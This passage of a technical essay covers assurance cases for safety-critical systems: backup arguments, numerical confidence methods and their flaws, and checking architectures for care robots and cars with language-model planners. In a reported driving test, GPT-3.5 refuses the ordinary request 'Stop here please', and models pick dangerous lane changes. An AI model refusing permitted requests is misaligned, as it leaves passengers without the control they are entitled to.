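*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, later addressed uncertainty about the two probabilities. One of its results lets assessors multiply the two claimed bounds and add their doubts about them. If they are 95% confident that A fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails in fewer than 1 in 100 million emergencies. This holds even if their doubts are not independent. *Modeling the probability of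 failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extended the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

A program can have a correct proof and still be imperfect. The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong, as the A320's landing conditions were in Warsaw. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect only if it never violates the safety property that matters, and their definition covers B's whole design, not just its software. They consider a chance of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible after thorough analysis, but admit that assessors have no experience estimating such chances. If B fails even once in testing, it is not perfect, and the designers must replace it.

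The rear car has a similar arrangement, with a learned planner as A and the verified braking controller as B, but it meets these conditions poorly. If B relies on a vision network for the distance, nobody could plausibly claim that it never fails. If A and B share a camera, the camera's errors belong in *C*. B's proof also assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but front drivers exceed this limit in 1 braking in 10,000, which is five times the total of 1 in 50,000. Most of these brakings would not end in a crash, but the designers would have to show this separately. The argument suits a reactor better, because the reactor's backup measures simple quantities and its proof does not depend on how another driver behaves.

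A backup can also act when it should not. At a power station, an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money, but an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway may cause the car behind to crash. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply the loss from a false activation by how often false activations occur, and add the result to the calculation.

Designers who try to suppress a safety monitor's false alarms can undo the protection it provides. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although others held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent unit measured the fuel level and generated a warning. The aircraft's warning computer disregarded it because it accepted that unit's alarms only if both main fuel computers had failed.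 Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers had added this condition to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

### Putting a number on confidence

The product for A and B concerns how often a system fails. Assessors may also want to know how likely the whole safety case is to be right. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate this from the assessors' confidence in each piece of evidence. Some methods use Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain statements through conditional probabilities. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives separate weights to belief, disbelief and ignorance.

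Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined 12 such proposals and published a shorter account in 2017. Most of the proposals came with one worked example and a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs and looked for results that made no sense, which they found for 9 of the 12. Bloomfield and Rushby go through several of these counterexamples:

- A claim rests on 20 smaller claims. Assessors are very confident in 19 of them and have almost no confidence in the other. Some methods still calculate high confidence in the main claim, though one unsupported part may be enough to make a system dangerous.
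- A method averages two claims with confidences of 95% and 50%, which gives 72.5%. If the designers divide the stronger claim into ten parts, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence.
- A case argues that the designers have dealt with every hazard on a list. As confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, calculated confidence in safety falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

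Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that one counterexample shows that a method can mislead, but not how often it does. They argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want regulators to rely on the numbers.

Bloomfield and Rushby previously proposed multiplying the confidences in all the claims or adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either for general use, because both always give a long argument very low confidence, however good it is. In their current method, the formula depends on how the claims are related. If each claim covers a different hazard, assessors take an average weighted by risk. If two claims support the same conclusion in different ways, assessors multiply the doubts. For example, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from analysis of the code leave doubts of 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

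Their main reply to the counterexamples is that assessors should calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound and resolving the defeaters. A claim with almost no support would fail that review, so nobody would average it with 19 good ones. This is a fair defence against the extreme cases, but it relies on reviewers to catch the error that Graydon and Holloway feared, so the calculation itself provides little protection. The reply also doesn't specify how weak a claim must be to fail. If 19 equally important claims have 99% confidence and a twentieth has 70%, the average is still 97.6%.

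For the list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the list is complete. If the first is 90%, then 85% confidence in completeness gives an overall confidence of 76.5%, and 0.01% gives 0.009%, which is much more sensible. The same rule works badly for their example of testing and code analysis. If assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are independent, multiplying lowers their combined confidence from 99.5% to just under 90%, less than the 95% from testing alone. Additional evidence should not reduce confidence merely because it may overlap with existing evidence. If the assessors instead used the 95% from testing for the case where the methods are not independent, their overall confidence would be about 99%.

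The case for numbers is stronger when assessors use them to find weak points. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk *R*, in which *P* is the probability that the safety case is right:

*R* = *P* × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the rear car's assurance case implies one crash in 10 million hours, and the assessors are 99% confident that the case is right. If it is wrong, the rate would be one crash in 10,000 hours. The overall risk is then about 11 crashes in 10 million hours, and about ten of those come from the 1% chance that the case is wrong. Lowering the crash rate implied by the case would therefore hardly reduce the overall risk. The designers would do better to look for mistakes in the case, or to make the car less dangerous when an assumption fails. Nobody can measure the assessors' confidence exactly, but the conclusion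 would be the same at 95%. Confidence would have to reach about 99.9% before the chance of a wrong case added no more risk than the case itself implies.

Supporters and critics of numerical risk estimates can both cite disasters. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number would have prevented. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low, while engineers had serious concerns that they had not expressed as numbers.

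### Leveson's criticism and the evidence about reviewers

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who write a safety case to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and to begin early enough to change the design. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

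The best-known example of this danger is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case should have revealed the design flaws that caused the fire, but the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. A manufacturer of self-driving cars with hundreds of millions of recorded miles could easily make the same mistake by assuming that its cars are safe in a new city or with a new software release.

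Assurance 2.0 partly answers this objection by making the search for defeaters a required step. The search will help only if the people doing it have the time, the knowledge and a reason to find problems. A manufacturer's own staff may lack that reason, so it matters whether an outsider reads the case. But one badly made safety case cannot show that detailed rules would have made the Nimrod safer, since the same people might have filled in a checklist just as carelessly.

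There is little evidence on how well reviewers judge assurance cases. Graydon and Holloway found an empirical assessment for only 2 of the 12 methods they examined. Bloomfield and Rushby mention several experiments, surveys and interviews in which few participants showed much enthusiasm for numerical methods. In one of these, by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". These studies provide more evidence of engineers' preferences than of whether their judgements are correct.

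A controlled experiment could measure that more directly. Researchers could plant errors in the rear car's case, such as a measured gap of 40.4 m instead of 41.4 m, or test drives that all took place in summer. They could then compare how many errors reviewers find with and without calculated confidence, and when told to attack the case or to confirm it.

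## Assurance cases for systems that contain a language model

A language model can make a machine unsafe even when the machine moves correctly. A care robot might smoothly carry water to a resident who must not drink, and a car might take its passengers onto an icy road it should have avoided. An assurance case for the machine has to cover the model's decisions as well as the machine's movements.

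### Three checks for a care-home robot

In May 2026, Bensalem and colleagues proposed a design with three layers of checks and illustrated it with a care-home robot. A caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which then has to pass each layer:

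1. The user layer compares the plan with the instruction, the home's policies and ethical rules. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is inside its operational design domain. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, but the robot may use it at low speed.
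3. The functional layer controls motion. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and a control barrier function limits the arm's force while it hands over the water. In Room 18, someone has moved the furniture, so this layer reports the obstacle and the robot gets a new plan.

Each layer has a contract, and the next layer assumes what that contract guarantees. When layers set different limits, the strictest applies. For example, the lowest maximum speed applies, and an area is forbidden if any layer forbids it.

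### The argument for separate layers

Suppose the robot makes the same plan from the same instruction on two days, but Room 15 is free on one and closed on the other. A checker that receives only the instruction and the plan must give the same result both times, so it either allows an unsafe visit or blocks a harmless one. A checker that also receives the state of the building still cannot predict whether a resident will step into the robot's path a minute later. The three checks therefore need information that becomes available at different times.

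Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that any adequate design has at least three separately certified stages. They derive this from three requirements:

- **Intent and policy.** The plan must pass this check before the robot acts, and the check may use only information available before the robot observes its surroundings.
- **Operating domain.** This check must use sensor data from the actual situation.
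- **Motion.** This check must apply to the robot's actual movements as they happen.

Each requirement sets a different time, so the need for three stages follows almost directly. The argument is therefore only as strong as the requirements.

They justify the requirement on intent on the grounds that physical actions often cannot be undone. That is a reason to check intent before the robot moves, but not before it looks around. A stationary robot could read its map and cameras and then check intent and domain together, which would leave two stages. A combined check might work better, because whether a visit would disturb a resident can depend on whether the resident is asleep. The robot would still have to watch for changes after setting off, but it could do that in the motion stage.

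If the requirement on the operating domain were dropped, engineers could establish the domain in advance by controlling the surroundings, as in a fenced warehouse with fixed lighting. Bensalem and colleagues object that assuming the worst case beforehand would block almost every useful action. The rear car is a counterexample, since its designers assume that the front car brakes as hard as allowed, and the rear car can still drive with a gap of 40.4 m. The requirement on motion also has exceptions. If a robot's motors are too weak to hurt anyone, its designers can establish the force limit before it moves. But these cases are narrow, and most robots that work among people need some check during movement.

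A single program could also carry out all the checks in sequence. Bensalem and colleagues count such a program as three layers with hidden boundaries, so it is hard to imagine a design that would refute their claim. Their practical argument is better: visible boundaries let an outside auditor test each layer separately. They also prove that a two-stage design cannot supply three separately measured probabilities, but a regulator who needs only the total risk could calculate it from two probabilities or measure it by testing the complete robot.

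### The numerical illustration

For the care-home robot, Bensalem and colleagues assume that the user layer works in 95% of runs, the operational layer in 90% and the functional layer in 92%. They call a run safe only if all three work.

| Calculation | Probability of a safe run |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from the three figures alone | 0.770 |
| Product, if failures are independent | 0.787 |
| Exact formula, with assumed rates of joint failure | 0.826 |
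| Chain rule, with assumed conditional probabilities | 0.857 |

The last two formulas are both exact, so they should give the same result for the same robot. Their results differ because their inputs contradict each other. The chain-rule calculation assumes that the operational layer works in 94% of the runs in which the user layer works. Together with the overall rates, this implies that both layers fail in 4.3% of runs, but the other calculation assumes 2%. With the 2% figure and the other assumed joint failure rates, the conditional probabilities would be about 0.916 and 0.949, and the chain rule would also give 0.826. The estimated benefit of filtering out bad plans early would then drop from 7 percentage points over the independent case to about 4.

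They call the inputs illustrative, and the measurements behind them come from quite different systems. One source for the 95% is a guardrail that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules in web tasks. For the operational layer, they start from a test in which language models failed to recognise 12.24% of out-of-scope questions, and 70.72% when the questions were disguised. The test did not measure whether a model can recognise a closed room, which is a different task.

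Even at 0.857, one run in seven would break at least one guarantee. A robot that makes one round a day would have about one such run a week. Some of these failures would be minor, but the overall figure counts a missed glass of water and a collision equally. It also cannot exceed the figure for the weakest layer, so if poor sensors reduced the operational layer's success rate to 75%, improving the other two layers could not raise the overall figure above 75%.

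### Why these numbers are not yet certificates

Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates a manufacturer could use now. One difficulty is that each step in a run depends on earlier steps. If the robot misreads the instruction at the start, it may make twenty bad decisions in a row, and an engineer who counted them as independent trials would misjudge the uncertainty.

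Engineers can avoid much of this problem by counting whole rounds. If 3,000 independent rounds all succeed, the 3/*p* rule supports a success rate of 99.9%, however strongly the steps within each round depend on one another. The test rounds still have to resemble later use. Success in one care home may be weak evidence of success in another, and a robot that stores information from earlier days may behave differently as its memory fills up.

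The paper also treats random sampling as a source of changing probabilities, because the same instruction can produce different plans. But randomness alone doesn't change the probabilities. Throws of a die vary, yet the probability of each number stays the same, and anyone can estimate it by throwing the die often enough. The probabilities of a model's plans do change if the supplier updates the model, someone rewrites its prompt or the residents start asking for different things.

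The other difficulty is that one language model may serve several layers. A model that both writes and checks the plan may misunderstand "rest period" both times. Tests of whole rounds include such joint failures, unlike separate tests of the layers. Bensalem and colleagues recommend basing the motion controller on equations that do not depend on the language model. They note that using a different language model in each layer helps less, because such models have learned from much of the same data and all the layers process the same plan.

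### A yes-or-no verdict on the operating domain

Although the overall scheme is probabilistic, the operational layer gives a definite verdict, which is always the same for a given estimate of the surroundings. Bensalem and colleagues describe this as an engineering choice that makes decisions easier to audit. After an accident, investigators can rerun the software on the recorded estimate and see why it let the robot proceed.

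Suppose a robot may drive only on dry floors. Its software estimates from a camera image how likely the floor is to be wet, and a checking layer approves the route if the estimate is below 5%. If the estimates are accurate on average, the floor is wet in 4 of every 100 situations with an estimate of 4%, and the layer approves the route in all 100. The check always gives the same result for the same image, so repeating it cannot correct a wrong approval.

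The verdict for one image is therefore deterministic, while the rate of wrong verdicts over many rounds is a probability. That rate depends on the threshold and on how often floors are wet. With a threshold of 1%, the system would approve fewer wet floors but stop the robot on more dry ones. If the cleaners began mopping during the robot's rounds, the rate of wrong approvals could rise with no change to the software.

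### Contracts that weaken gradually

Under an ordinary contract, a component has no obligations once its assumption is false, however small the violation. This causes problems when a program generates a controller from a contract. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that such controllers sometimes stop responding usefully after a violation. For example, a controller built on the assumption that two requests never arrive together might ignore all later requests after two do arrive together.

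An early remedy limited how long the damage lasts. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, generated controllers for which a finite number of assumption violations can cause only a finite number of guarantee violations. This property is useful for a controller that can recover and serve the next request, but it is too weak for the rear car because it still permits a collision.

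Bensalem and colleagues instead want a numerical limit, so that the guarantee weakens at most in proportion to the violation. The rear car's gap can meet this condition if the guarantee limits the energy of an impact rather than its speed. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s², the gap is 2.8 m too short and allows an impact at 4.7 m/s. A shortfall one-tenth as large still allows an impact at 1.5 m/s, because the energy of the impact is proportional to the shortfall but its speed is not.

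Engineers can also derive a subsystem's assumptions about its neighbours from the disturbances it can tolerate. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) calculates the largest disturbance under which each subsystem still meets its own requirement, and uses this as the assumption. For example, if the rear car keeps a measured gap of 43.4 m, its controller can tolerate distance errors of up to 3 m, so the camera's contract does not need to guarantee errors within 1 m.

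No comparable measure exists for many logical rules. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) weakens assumptions after a violation and, where necessary, the guarantees too. It notes that researchers still lack a meaningful number for comparing two temporal-logic formulas when neither implies the other. Instructions in ordinary language are even harder to compare. "Change lanes after the lorry passes" and "change lanes before the lorry passes" differ by one word, but the second could cause a crash. Even where engineers can measure violations, Bensalem and colleagues keep the domain check, because a robot that has left its domain may be far outside any tolerance.

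### Keeping the language model out of the trusted core

Zheng and colleagues published a different plan in October 2026, a research agenda they call the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including language models. In the Stack, these models may interpret scenes, draft specifications and propose plans, but other software determines whether the machine may act on the results.

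The Stack groups its methods into design, testing and formal verification. In the design group, foundation models work through explicit scene descriptions and defined interfaces. The results of testing and verification feed a Simplex arrangement that runs in the machine, where the monitor can correct individual commands as well as switch to the fallback controller. Engineers prove properties of the monitor, the interfaces and the fallback controller, but do not try to prove the foundation model correct.

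A foundation model can write parts of the monitor if an independent checker tests each proposal and returns any counterexample so that the model can try again.

The weakest part of this plan is the step that turns the world into a description. Suppose a camera network gives a 60% probability that a shape is a pedestrian, but the software that builds the scene description leaves the shape out. The car may then hit someone even if every later calculation is correct. Zheng and colleagues recognise this problem and want each interface to pass on the uncertainty, the source of the information and the conditions under which it is valid. They also want components to be able to return "unknown", and they list reliable ways of doing this among the open research problems.

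### What a regulator would have to accept

To approve the care-home robot under the three-layer scheme, a regulator would have to accept a probability that the language model's plans respect the caregiver's intentions and the home's policies. The regulator would also have to believe that the test rounds were representative and that the probability has not changed since those rounds.

Under the Stack, the regulator could instead examine a proof about the monitor and the fallback. The proof depends on premises about the sensors, and it assumes that a safe action is available and that the designers have written down the harms that matter. Zheng and colleagues warn against reducing this mixture of proofs, tests and operating records to a single confidence score, so the regulator would also have to judge whether this evidence fits together.

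For collisions, the Stack seems the better basis, because engineers can define a collision precisely and a monitor can override any plan that would cause one. It offers less protection against the robot giving a glass of water to a resident who must not drink. A monitor can prevent that only if someone has written a rule about the resident and the robot knows who is in the room. Nobody can write down every such rule, so an assurance case also needs some evidence of how often the model judges correctly.

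The proposals can also be combined, with the verified monitor and fallback serving as the functional layer. A regulator could then require separate figures for collisions, policy breaches and failed tasks, which would be more useful than a single probability that everything goes well.

### The rear car with a language-model planner

Suppose the manufacturer of the rear car adds a language model that listens to the passengers and chooses the speed, lane and route. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with Talk2Drive, open-source software that transcribes speech, has a language model choose a command and sends it to the vehicle. They spoke 30 instructions to each of four models.

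| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | More than 17 s | 105.1 s |

If the rear car had to wait for GPT-5.2 before braking, its safe gap at 20 m/s would rise from 40.4 m to about 132 m for the mean delay and 193 m for the longest measured delay. The longest measured delay is not a safe upper limit, because a test of 30 instructions cannot rule out that up to 9.5% of delays are longer. Newer models may be faster, but the braking controller should not wait for any language model.

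The software also selected some dangerous commands. When a driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo returned a refusal. In another run, the speech recogniser returned no text for an instruction to slow down and move right, and the software still selected a move to the left. The models agreed with a simple keyword program on 57% to 70% of instructions, but this does not measure accuracy, because the keyword program itself responded to "Please speed up" by changing lanes.

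*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two templates for arguing about such instructions, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it carries out safe ones. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation, since "reverse" may be harmless in an empty car park and deadly on a motorway. The templates help engineers list the situations, but engineers still have to test how often the planner makes the right choice.

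The earlier assurance case for the rear car had four numbered claims. The planner affects all four to some extent and requires two more.

| Claim | With the planner | After the supplier updates the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The braking rule prevents a collision within the stated limits | Still proved, if separate software caps acceleration and the planner cannot override the brakes | The proof stands; check the cap and the connections |
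| 2. The distance is accurate to 1 m in 99.9% of brakings | Still statistical, if the distance does not come from the planner | Check that speeds, gaps and weather still match the tests |
| 3. The front car stays within 8 m/s² in 99.99% of brakings | Still statistical, but depends on which cars the planner follows | Compare with new traffic records |
| 4. The car's brakes and delay stay within limits in 99.99% of brakings | Unchanged, if braking never waits for the planner | Repeat the timing tests if they share a computer |
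| 5. The car is in its domain and starts with a safe gap | Previously a condition of the case; now depends on the planner's choices | Test again, unless separate software enforces it |
| 6. The planner rejects dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones | New and probabilistic | Test again |

Claim 5 is easy to miss. The original case covered one lane, but a planner that changes lanes can put the car 5 m behind another one, where the braking proof does not apply. The main claim allows a collision in up to 0.2% of brakings, and claims 2 to 4 already account for 0.12%, which leaves 0.08% for claim 5. If nothing restricts the planner, the engineers need about 3,750 independent brakings without a violation to support that limit with 95% confidence, and they must repeat the test after each update.

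Alternatively, they could add ordinary software that blocks a lane change unless the gap in the new lane is long enough and blocks routes outside the domain. Claim 5 would then depend on that software and its sensors. The planner could still make bad choices, but most of them would delay the vehicle instead of causing a crash.

### When the supplier updates the model

Bensalem and colleagues write that the structure of the contracts carries over to a new model, but engineers must estimate all the probabilities again from new runs. Zheng and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that engineers need not verify the whole system again if the new component meets the same contracts and its outputs keep the same meaning.

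The difference is smaller than it looks, because engineers usually need new tests to show that a learned component still meets its contract. They save work mainly on claims that never depended on the model, such as the proof of the braking rule. This is a strong reason to keep as many claims as possible independent of the model.

An update can also change the meaning of an output without changing its form. Suppose a perception model used to report the distance from the front bumper, and the new version reports it from the camera, 2 m further back. Both versions give a number in metres, so both would pass an automatic format check. But the car would overestimate every gap by 2 m, which is more than the 1 m error the braking proof allows for.

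Engineers can find some changes with little effort by running the new version on recorded scenes and instructions and comparing its outputs with the old version's. This replay does not show how the new version's choices would affect what the car encounters next. If the new version chooses the fast lane more often, for example, the car will meet situations that the recordings don't contain.

Feakins and colleagues point out that a car maker that buys a general-purpose model cannot choose its training data and has little access to its technical details, although safety engineers are used to tracing a component from its data to its tests. If the supplier can also change the model without notice, the car maker does not know which version its cars are using. It could avoid this by buying a fixed version and choosing when to replace it.

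### Language models that write or review assurance cases

Because assurance cases are long, several researchers have tried using language models to draft them or find objections to them. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on these uses, 8 of which tested how well the method worked. In one test, a model fully identified more than half of the objections people had listed to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider.

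That result is weak evidence about real cases. Graydon and Lehman of NASA note that the examples were small and came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have reproduced material from their training data. They conclude that none of the studies showed the method to be effective.

Later work has not settled the question. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models produce 960 reviews of four assurance cases. The cases had no agreed list of errors, so the researchers could not calculate what share of the errors the models found or how many of the models' complaints were justified. Instead, one of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were.

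Some of the reviews were helpful. One model identified that a case for a drug pump gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. Others referred to parts of a case that did not exist or missed duplicate labels despite instructions to find them. The models also scored the quality of each case, and their scores agreed no better than chance. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement, nine of the 12 results were negative and the highest was 0.15. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

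Human experts are not a reliable standard either. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports low agreement between two safety experts who judged objections written by a language model. One of the assurance cases it examines is for adaptive cruise control, which does much the same job as the rear car's software.

Cases with planted errors would be a clearer test of models, and of human reviewers. Graydon and Lehman also want to know how well people supervise a model's work, since checking a fluent draft is a different task from thinking through the hazards oneself. They suggest comparing the models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common objections.
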